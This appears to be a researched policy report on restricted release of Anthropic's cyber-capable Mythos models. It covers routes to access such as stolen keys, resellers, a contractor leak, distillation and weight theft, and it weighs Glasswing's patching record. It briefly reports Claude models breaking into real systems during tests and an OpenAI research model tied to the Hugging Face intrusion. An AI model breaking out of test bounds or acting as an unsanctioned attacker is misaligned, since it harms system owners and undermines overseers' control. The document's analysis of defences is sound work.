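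But if harnesses and skilled operators are scarce, the attackers who have them are mostly states. A strong state service is less limited by expertise than a novice is, and the groups behind GTG-1002 and GTG-10007 had both built their own harnesses. The harness argument therefore suggests that states were closer to an equivalent of Mythos in April than AISI's comparison of models implies.

A stronger model can work with a simpler harness, so it is most useful to people who could not have built an elaborate one. Anthropic's harness for Mythos Preview was fairly simple, yet it was enough for company engineers with no security training. Withholding such a model denies people who lack security expertise a substitute for it.

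That protection lasts only while good harnesses are hard to get. One person can write a harness and share it with thousands of others, as programmers did with earlier hacking tools, and free ones are already circulating. A novice who downloads a model and a harness still has to choose targets and understand the results, but agents are taking over some of that work too.

### What could lengthen the lag

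The best open models of 2026 came mainly from Chinese companies, so a shortage of chips in China could slow their development. Chinese developers had been able to use Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026) describes a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad.

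Longer intervals between releases would increase the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose an open model is five months behind on the day of its release and the next one comes six months later. The lag grows to 11 months by then and averages eight. With 12 months between releases, it grows to 17 months and averages 11. But this applies to a single developer, and attackers can switch if Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba publishes an equally good model in the meantime.

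Chinese companies might also do more with the chips they have. Moonshot says better design and training methods made K3's use of computing power 250 percent more efficient. The rule would affect attackers much less than developers, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

The Chinese government could restrict open models too. In October its commerce ministry proposed that companies get approval before they share frontier AI models and some other technologies internationally. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, think the reaction was overblown because open-source technology would get automatic approval, but they note that others see the proposal as a framework for stricter control later. The government could then stop automatic approvals if it came to fear attacks with Chinese models or wanted to keep the best ones for its own services. That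 would delay foreign criminals but leave Chinese state hackers with full access.

Another possibility is that Chinese developers learn less about hacking from American models. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and according to The Decoder, K3's weak hacking results fit that allegation. A model trained on the answers of a public version that blocks hacking requests would learn little about hacking. If this is happening, safeguards slow down open models as well as individual attackers.

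None of these measures affects models that have already been released. An attacker who has a copy of K3.1 Pro can keep it, put it in a better harness next year and run it on cheaper chips. Slower releases would delay the first open equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra, but attackers who already have the equivalent of Mythos 5 would still have it.

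## Stolen, resold and copied access to restricted models

Attackers who don't want to wait for an open-weight equivalent may try to reach the restricted model through somebody else's account, a careless supplier or a spy inside the company. An AI developer can also train its own model to imitate a stronger one. Most known attempts reached only models already on general sale.

### Stolen keys and resellers

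Companies that build products on an AI model connect to it with a key, a long password that the model's developer uses to identify and bill each customer. Criminals steal these keys from customers or find them in published code. According to Anthropic, a thief can sell the key, run attacks at the victim's expense and hide their own identity by using the victim's account.

A stolen key costs little to use, but the attacker needs the skill to steal one or a seller to buy it from. It works until its owner or the developer notices. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks, while the activist in GTG-50029 used a supply of stolen keys to run a month-long campaign. If a key lasts three weeks on average, a six-month operation needs about nine. A gang that steals passwords for a living can keep finding new keys more easily than someone who bought a single one.

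Resellers offer discounted access, often through stolen keys that they replace as the old ones fail. Buyers need almost no skill, so this route suits novices and people in countries that the developer does not serve. Buyers may not get the model they paid for. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 advertised cheap access to Claude, but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. Resellers can also keep whatever their customers type, which is a greater risk for an intelligence service than for a novice.

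A stolen key gives the thief only what its owner was allowed to use. Most of Anthropic's customers have never had access to Mythos, so most stolen keys work only on a public model with its safeguards still in place.

This limit stopped GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who tried more than a dozen times to reach an unreleased Claude model. The attacker was experienced, having earlier targeted hotel-booking and financial technology companies and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for about 26 gigabytes of data from one of them. The attacker then broke into an AI vendor's test system and stole its keys to several developers' models. A follow-on campaign hit roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, but neither it nor the stolen keys gave the attacker access to the unreleased model.

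The GTG-50020 case is the best evidence that a restriction can stop a capable criminal who is trying to get past it. But Anthropic can count only the attempts it noticed, and a more careful attacker with a vetted customer's login might have passed for that customer.

### The leak of Mythos Preview

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model's restricted release. One of them worked for Anthropic as a third-party contractor, according to Fortune (2026), and the group also used information from an earlier leak at an AI training company. The group still had access on 23 April.

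The group that gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model used it regularly but not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* adds that Anthropic had no evidence the incident extended beyond the vendor, though its full scope was still unclear. It is also unclear how long the group kept its access after 23 April.

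In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no malicious activity on Mythos, but that finding covers a period when outsiders had the model. The finding is consistent with the April leak if the group was merely curious.

An attacker who happens to know the right contractor can get access to a restricted model for almost nothing. A novice might get lucky this way once, but a state service can bribe or threaten a contractor, or get one of its own people hired. The access lasts until the developer finds it and shuts it off.

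Leaks also become more likely as more people get legitimate access. If each authorised user has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking access in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 5 percent with 50 organisations of ten users each, and about 78 percent with 200 organisations of 75 users each. The real leak happened on the first day of a small programme, which suggests that the risk per person was higher than in this example, or that vendors were less secure than the selected partners.

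### Distillation by Chinese developers

Distillation requires many of a model's answers and enough computing power to train another model on them. It is therefore an option for AI developers, and criminals benefit only if a developer publishes the new model's weights.

In February 2026, Anthropic said that Chinese developers had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. By September the company had identified further campaigns by seven Chinese developers, the largest of which far exceeded everything it had reported in February. The table gives the five for which Anthropic published totals. The daily averages are approximate and cover different periods.

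| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

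At an assumed price of two cents per exchange, Alibaba's campaign would have cost about $3 million. A company of its size can easily afford that, and it would have paid less if some of the accounts used stolen keys or credit cards.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. One Moonshot customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a single person for analysis and unknowingly sent it to an American company. Anthropic's decision not to offer Claude in China failed to keep this customer from using it, but the customer lost the secrecy an intelligence service would want.

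All these campaigns targeted publicly available models. Anthropic has seen no attempt to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, and a company without access to a model cannot collect millions of answers from it. The only known misuse of the newer models involved Fable, the public version. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, but it gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model because they considered their safeguards weaker.

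Fable's safeguards worked, but Z.ai could still learn from other models. Its GLM-5.3 later became the best open model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. How much the copied answers contributed is unknown, since Z.ai also did its own training. The case suggests that one developer's strict safeguards delay copying much less if a rival sells a similar model with weaker safeguards.

Blocking answers about hacking may not be enough either. Anthropic found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities, including in hacking, even when the copied exchanges contain little about them. Better general reasoning helps with most tasks, including finding flaws in code. This weakens the idea that Kimi K3 was poor at hacking simply because it had learned from a version of Claude that refused such requests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting distillation as dangerous, but the mechanism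 is plausible.

A developer copying a model may not need millions of its answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models. The project does not show that small sets of answers can also teach hacking skills, but if they can, even a brief leak of a restricted model could be valuable to a rival developer.

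### The dispute over how much distillation matters

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to CyberScoop, the agencies also considered distillation a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI.

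China's foreign ministry replied the next day that the country's progress came from self-reliance, although its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said she had not read the reports (Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026)). The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique, pointed out that some American companies had distilled Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)).

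The two governments were partly arguing about different things. The ministry defended distillation, which is indeed common and not in itself illegal, but Anthropic's complaint is about fake accounts, stolen keys and the use of its answers without permission. A US official told Reuters that at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but had made no concrete commitments.

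The same official said that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side has an interest in having its account believed. Training the same model with and without American models' answers would be a good test. The Chinese companies could do this but have little reason to publish the results.

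If open models catch up mainly through distillation, stopping it could make attackers wait many months longer for an open equivalent of a restricted model. If distillation is one factor among several, better defences against it would add much less delay. Kratsios has argued that the distilled models' abilities may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

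### Theft of the model itself

A thief who copies a model's weights, or parameters, can use it as freely and for as long as an open-weight model.

Few attackers could steal a model's weights. RAND's 2024 framework for securing model weights has five classes of attacker: amateurs; opportunistic professionals; criminal syndicates and insiders; leading states in standard operations; and the most capable states in top-priority operations. It compares a syndicate's operation to about ten experienced people working for several months with up to $1 million. A top-priority state operation might have 1,000 people, years of preparation and up to $1 billion. A state can also intercept communications.

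The framework predates today's hacking agents, which let ten people do work that once took many more. But a gang would still need expensive hardware to run the stolen model and a way to make money from it, such as demanding a ransom from the developer or selling the model to a government. A state that wants to hack for years, or to help its own AI companies, has a more obvious use for the weights. It would also want to keep the theft secret, so other attackers would gain nothing, whereas a criminal who published the weights would give everyone the model.

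Spies are already interested in AI companies. In 2024, US prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood warned that methods of stealing American AI would tend to escalate until China's security services were providing substantial support. Neither the indictment nor the testimony is evidence that anyone has stolen the weights of a restricted model.

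A test in October 2026 gave mixed evidence about Anthropic's defences. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how Cathedral, a security startup, used AI agents to exploit flaws in business software that Anthropic had bought from other companies. The agents got in within 12 hours and reached pay details and internal chats about advanced models, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026). Anthropic said that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, and that it never reached any model weights. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day.

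Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating what the test meant for national security. Access to the chats is indeed far from access to the model weights, but a state intelligence service could use the chats to learn which employees work on the models and then spend a year trying to recruit one.

Anthropic had already promised to improve its security after Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, attributes those incidents to a failure of operational security and to flaws in the models' behaviour. Keeping a model inside a test is a different task from protecting its weights from theft, but both depend on careful control of the company's systems and suppliers.

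### Which attackers can use these routes

The table gives a rough judgement of each attacker's best route.

| Attacker | Likeliest route | Cost to the attacker | How long it lasts | What it usually reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | A reseller | A small fee and the risk of fraud | Until the reseller's keys fail | A public model, or a fake |
| Activist | Stolen keys | Time and some skill | Weeks | A public model |
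| Criminal group | Stolen keys or a breached vendor | Skilled work | Weeks, longer with new keys | A public model, rarely a restricted one |
| State service with a small budget | False identities or a recruited contractor | Staff time and perhaps a bribe | Until the developer notices | A public model, sometimes a restricted one |
| Strong state service | A recruited insider or theft of the weights | Possibly millions of dollars and years of work | Permanently, if it gets the weights | A restricted model |

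Anthropic's record of misuse fits the upper rows well. Between December 2025 and August 2026, the company found no misuse of Fable or Mythos apart from Z.ai's attempt at distillation. But Mythos Preview was in restricted release for less than five months of that time, and Fable for less than three.

The record is also better evidence about criminals than about states. Criminals tend to reveal themselves when they demand a ransom or sell what they stole, and their victims can then help investigators trace the attack, whereas a spy agency may never contact its victim. Suppose Anthropic had a 60 percent chance of catching each gang that misused Mythos and a 10 percent chance of catching each careful state service. If five gangs had misused it, Anthropic would have missed all of them only 1 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for five state services.

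State-linked users can get accounts. In its September report, Anthropic wrote that biology researchers tied to adversarial states "routinely evade our access controls" to use its public models. One method it listed was abusing an arrangement under which it does not keep customers' data. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, reported that the company had introduced automated monitoring for customers with such arrangements. That should make misuse easier to detect, but it cannot detect use of a model that a state has stolen and runs on its own computers.

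## What defenders gain and lose while access is restricted

Restriction delays some attackers by weeks and others by months. The delay prevents some attacks by itself, but its lasting value depends on whether defenders fix the flaws before those attackers get a substitute. Vetted users have found a very large number of flaws since April 2026, but it is much less clear how many they have fixed.

### From finding a flaw to being protected

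Suppose a model finds a flaw in the software a hospital uses to share X-rays. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, because models also raise false alarms. The software's maker then has to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and release it. Finally, the hospital has to install the fix, and it is no safer until it does.

If finding the flaw takes eight weeks, confirming it takes one, fixing it and releasing the fix takes four, and installing the fix takes eight, the hospital is protected after 21 weeks. A model that finds the flaw in a day cuts this to about 13 weeks, and a model even better at finding flaws can hardly cut it further. If the model finds a hundred flaws at once, the later stages will take longer because the same few people have to deal with them all.

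Anthropic described this problem in May, six weeks after Project Glasswing began. It wrote that progress used to depend on how fast people could find flaws, and now depended on how fast they could verify, disclose and patch them. By convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps the details private for 90 days. If the software's maker releases a fix sooner, the finder usually waits about 45 more days so that users can install it. This works well only if attackers don't find the same flaw in the meantime, and they become more likely to find it as they get similar models.

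Releasing a fix also carries a risk, because attackers can study it to learn what was wrong. Google's researchers have found an AI system that turned new fixes into attacks. A burst of fixes while defenders have early access could therefore leave owners who install none of them worse off than before.

### What Project Glasswing has found and fixed

By late May, Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The 150 organisations that joined in June came from 15 countries, according to CyberScoop.

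The latest total is far higher. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of all these flaws have so far been rated high or critical. The partners' figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times greater.

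These figures count flaws found, and outsiders cannot tell how many the partners have fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that when companies such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly patch their own software, the fixes do not appear in Anthropic's public records. Partners probably fix flaws faster than volunteers, since they have paid programmers and control their own code. In May, Anthropic reported that business customers had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with its Claude Security product. They used Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, so at least some of this work did not need a restricted model.

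The open-source results are easier to check. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that follows each flaw its models find.

| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087, of which 3,225 had no outside review |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
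| Fix released | 629 |
| Fix widely installed | Unknown |

Maintainers had released fixes for about 12 percent of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Roughly 28,000 possible flaws had not reached a reviewer or a maintainer. Maintainers had released about 26 fixes a week since early September, when the dashboard showed 421. At that pace, they would need more than three years to fix the other 4,458 reported flaws. It may take less time, because many reports were recent and Anthropic may have missed some fixes.

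In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. At the time, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic estimated it had reported, so the average probably covers only those 75. If the other 455 take six months each, the average for all 530 will be about five months.

### What outside checks found

Bruce Schneier complained early on that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). The most thorough outside check since then is *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. It counts only 217 fixes, not 629, in the detailed list that accompanies Anthropic's dashboard. A similar gap already existed in September. Whichever figure is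 right, most of the reported flaws have no known fix.

VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2 percent of the reviewed flaws are real. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. But Anthropic's percentage covers only flaws that outside firms reviewed, and it includes duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer sees no need to fix. The scanning service leaves more of the checking to maintainers. Both figures can therefore be accurate, and curl's better reflects how much work the reports create.

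Claude's severity ratings are less reliable. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent of the same flaws. Garrity also found 18 flaws that someone had fixed before Anthropic reported them. If other defenders can find flaws that are still waiting to be reported, attackers can probably find them too.

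VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits Anthropic with finding, and concludes that the danger was exaggerated. At the historical rate of 5 to 6 percent, attackers would have exploited 22 to 27 of them. But many of the flaws became public only recently, and attacks would also be rare if users had installed the fixes in time.

OpenAI's much broader programme should help more kinds of defenders, but its number of members says little about how many flaws they have fixed.

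### Gold Eagle

If many organisations scan the same code, a maintainer may receive several reports of the same flaw. The White House (2026) launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle on 14 July, under an executive order from June, partly to prevent this duplication. Gold Eagle is meant to collect reports of flaws from government and industry and tell defenders which to deal with first. According to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026), the order assigns the work to six officials, including the treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.

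Gold Eagle could help defenders confirm and install fixes faster, but it mostly coordinates and does not order companies to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. A list of serious, unfixed flaws would be valuable to any hostile state service.

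Companies also have reasons not to take part. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a lawyer's warning that banks could expose themselves to regulators or lawsuits by submitting their flaws. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts called the government's promises overblown but said the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. The White House said that Gold Eagle had begun taking in flaws, but Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone fixed them.

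### The odds of finishing first

Commey also gives a formula for the chance that a defender-first window succeeds. Success means a typical vetted defender is protected before capable attackers find a substitute and before the window ends.

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

Here μ is the defenders' deployment rate (their average time to protection is 1/μ years), λ_S is the rate at which capable attackers find substitutes, and τ is the length of the window in years. The first part of the formula is the defenders' chance of beating the attackers with no deadline. The second part is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window ends.

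Commey's illustrative rates are 2.5 a year for defenders and 0.95 for attackers, which means they would take about 5 and 13 months on average to finish. Without a deadline, defenders would finish first 72 percent of the time (2.5/3.45). With a five-month window, roughly the time between the release of Claude Mythos 5 and that of a comparable open-weight model, there is a 76 percent chance that at least one side finishes before it closes. Defenders therefore have a 55 percent chance of finishing first within the window (0.72 × 0.76). Attackers finish first 21 percent of the time, and in the remaining 24 percent neither side finishes in time.

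| Case | Defenders' average time | Attackers' average time | Window | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commey's illustrative rates | 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 5 months | 55% |
| Window twice as long | 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 10 months | 68% |
| Defenders twice as fast | 2.4 months | 12.6 months | 5 months | 77% |
| Commey's slow case | 24 months | 3 months | 12 months | 11% |

In the slow case (μ = 0.5, λ_S = 4), a longer window would hardly help, because defenders would succeed only 11.1 percent of the time even if the window were permanent. With the first set of rates, defenders gain more by working twice as fast than by having twice as much time.

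In the formula, the result also depends heavily on the attacker. With defenders at 2.5 and a five-month window, the defenders' chance of success is 65 percent against a criminal who has no other route to the capability, but 36 percent against a state service that needs an average of three months to find a substitute.

Nobody has measured these rates, so the percentages only illustrate how the race works. The formula assumes that defenders are equally likely to finish in any week, including the first. This means about 5 percent would have protection within a week, which is hard to believe if they still have to write, test and install a fix. The formula therefore probably overstates the benefit of short windows. It also leaves out faulty fixes, uneven installation and leaks like the Mythos Preview leak in April.

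### Leaked warnings and hurried fixes

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026) reports that security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready, and many people feared that attackers with AI would find them first. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

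Attackers can learn from a rumour about a flaw where to look, and a model needs far less computing to search one program than every program on the internet. Site owners have no patch to install yet, so they must accept the risk or block access to their sites. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported that by 26 October, still in the first days of this case, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass attacks. Restricting a model would not prevent such leaks, because the vetted people who find flaws with it, and the maintainers they tell, can also reveal them.

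Owners who rush to install fixes also risk causing outages. The US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the NSA to hurried patching of flaws that AI had found. It was one of several between 11 and 17 November. Others hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase and Apple, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. Only the NSA's outage has a known link to patching. The Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026) found no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

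Restricting access keeps the risk of attack lower for a few months, which gives owners time to test fixes before installing them. Suppose testing a fix takes ten days, the chance of a break-in during that time is 0.1 percent, and a break-in would cost $2 million. Waiting then costs $2,000 on average. If skipping the tests adds a 2 percent risk of a $200,000 outage, it costs $4,000 on average, so the owner should test first. But if AI raises the chance of a break-in to 1 percent, waiting costs $20,000 on average, and the owner should install the fix at once.

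AI can both find flaws and write fixes, but the fixes still need testing. The Hacker News cites work by the companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-generated patches can create new security problems.

### Defenders without access

Many organisations benefit from Glasswing without belonging to it. A clinic that runs Windows gets Microsoft's fixes even if it has no access to Mythos. Lack of access matters more for software that no vetted organisation maintains, such as a small firm's own web shop or a records system written for one region's hospitals.

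Suppose vetted defenders maintain the software that contains 70 percent of a clinic's serious flaws, and they fix 55 percent of those flaws before attackers catch up. About 39 percent of the clinic's serious flaws will then be fixed in time. For a hospital that mostly runs local software, with only 20 percent of its serious flaws in the vetted defenders' products, the figure is 11 percent.

Small firms can now apply for access themselves, but they have to meet security requirements. Anthropic requires organisations in its lowest tier, Defense Access, to use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days. On 15 December it will ban long-lived keys. A small firm that tests other companies' security must meet further requirements for the next tier, including a business registration at least a year old and two testers with recognised certificates. Anthropic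 aims to decide on applications for that tier within two weeks but says high demand is slowing reviews. A security company also needs separate approval to use the models for its clients, which matters to small firms because many have no security staff of their own.

The tiers differ greatly in practice. The Hacker News reports a test of 50 hacking tasks with Claude Opus 5.5. Without vetted access, the safeguards blocked every task on the first prompt. They still blocked 46 with Defense Access but none with Red Team Access, which let the model complete 34, as many as with no safeguards. Individuals, including volunteer maintainers, can get only Defense Access, while Anthropic is moving existing Glasswing members to its highest tier. Defense Access lets users check flaws, so a maintainer may not need the blocked abilities, but an independent researcher who wants to prove that a flaw is dangerous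 might need them.

Since August, Anthropic has also offered the restricted model's output without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 can run in the background of a security product and return only a particular output, such as a list of suggested patches. The user cannot ask it for an exploit. Such products could help firms without security experts, if those firms can afford them and have someone who can install the fixes.

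Volunteer maintainers often need time more than access to the models. In May, several told Anthropic that they were severely overloaded, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. The 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, an average of about 7.5 each. If each report takes eight hours to check and fix, a volunteer with five free hours a week would need 12 weeks to handle that many, almost all of the 90 days before the details normally become public. Anthropic has given $4 million to open-source security organisations. It has also set up a $35 million fund to help projects find and patch flaws, but the fund consists of Claude credits, which cannot pay volunteers to take time off work.

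Hospitals outside the United States have less official help. The executive order behind Gold Eagle also directs US agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including leading AI models where appropriate, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). A foreign hospital must rely on its own government, rely on its software suppliers or successfully apply to an American company. Even in the United States, it was unclear at launch who would be able to use Gold Eagle, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* (2026).

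### When safeguards stop a defender

Safeguards can also block a defender in the middle of an attack, as they did when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Commey, Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, but they refused because the requests contained real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open model that it ran on its own machines, which also kept the evidence away from outside companies. Hugging Face did not say whose models had refused, but Forlini reported that they were Anthropic's.

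OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards, so the attacking model had fewer restrictions than the commercial models the defenders tried first. But the case doesn't show how often such refusals happen or how much time the defenders lost to this one. It is also unclear whether the commercial models would have done the job better than GLM-5.2 if they had not refused.

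Vetted access should prevent some of these refusals, since Defense Access covers incident response and malware analysis. But even a two-day review is too slow against attackers like the ShinyHunters affiliates, who could take over a company's systems in hours. Companies therefore need to apply for access before an attack. Hugging Face recommended that commercial models keep their safeguards and that defenders have a tested model ready on their own machines for work the commercial models refuse. Commey suggests an emergency mode that a provider could open to identified responders for a single incident. The provider would keep records and review them afterwards.

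### Money for restriction or for repair

*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that governments and companies focus too much on keeping strong models from attackers, which draws money and political attention away from patching and more resilient systems. It says attackers will get similar models anyway, so the months of restriction are wasted unless defenders use them to prepare. It also notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting CISA's budget by $700 million for 2027.

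Anthropic replies that defenders need time to patch. In August it wrote that restricting access through Glasswing had given them time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. More money would not remove the need for time, because new programmers must learn the code before they can safely change it, and owners must test a fix before they install it. The Stimson Center accepts that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

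The Stimson Center does not show that restriction took money from patching. The proposed cut to CISA was a separate decision, and Anthropic paid for most of Glasswing's support, largely in credits. The point about attention is more convincing. With Commey's illustrative rates, speeding up defenders improves the odds more than lengthening the window does, and open-source maintainers have so far been slow. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

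Recent attacks also support the case for spending more on basic defences. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes a November warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre about attacks by AI agents. The agents exploited only known weaknesses, and the attackers used cheap open models or illegal resellers. Installing the available fixes might have kept many of them out.

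## Governments with privileged access and governments shut out

A gated release divides governments, as well as attackers, into those with access and those without. The developer's home government can use a restricted model for spying and can order the developer to cut off others' access. In June 2026 the US government did both with Anthropic's newest models.

### What American agencies have used Mythos for

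The NSA, which hacks foreign networks and protects American ones, was the first US agency publicly linked to Mythos Preview. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April, citing two sources, that the agency was using the model. British intelligence agencies said they also had access, through AISI. At the time, the NSA's parent, the Department of Defense, was trying to drop Anthropic as a supplier. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or the development of autonomous weapons. Defense officials then labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic challenged the label in court and lost, Croxton (2026) reported in September.

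On 21 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, had no access to the model and that Anthropic had only briefed it on what the model could do. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House was discussing wider use with the company. But in June, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) found that agencies were still waiting for instructions.

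The NSA first used Mythos on its own systems and then looked for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. In June the Financial Times reported that the agency had turned to offensive work. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, about six Anthropic engineers were at the NSA to adapt the model, which the agency could use to break into networks in China or Iran. TechRepublic's summary of the same Financial Times report says only that the NSA was exploring offensive uses, and that it was unclear whether Mythos had played a part in live operations.

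Two months later the work still seemed experimental. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the NSA was testing whether Mythos could hack into highly protected foreign networks. *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of a New York Times article, adds that the agency was checking American military networks and looking for weak points in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian infrastructure.

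The NSA, a strong state intelligence service, has access to Mythos, so gated release does not keep the model from all state services, only from those outside the developer's circle of trusted governments. The NSA's defensive and spying jobs can also conflict, because it can either report a flaw to the software's maker or keep it for spying. Outsiders cannot tell how often it has done either with flaws found using Mythos.

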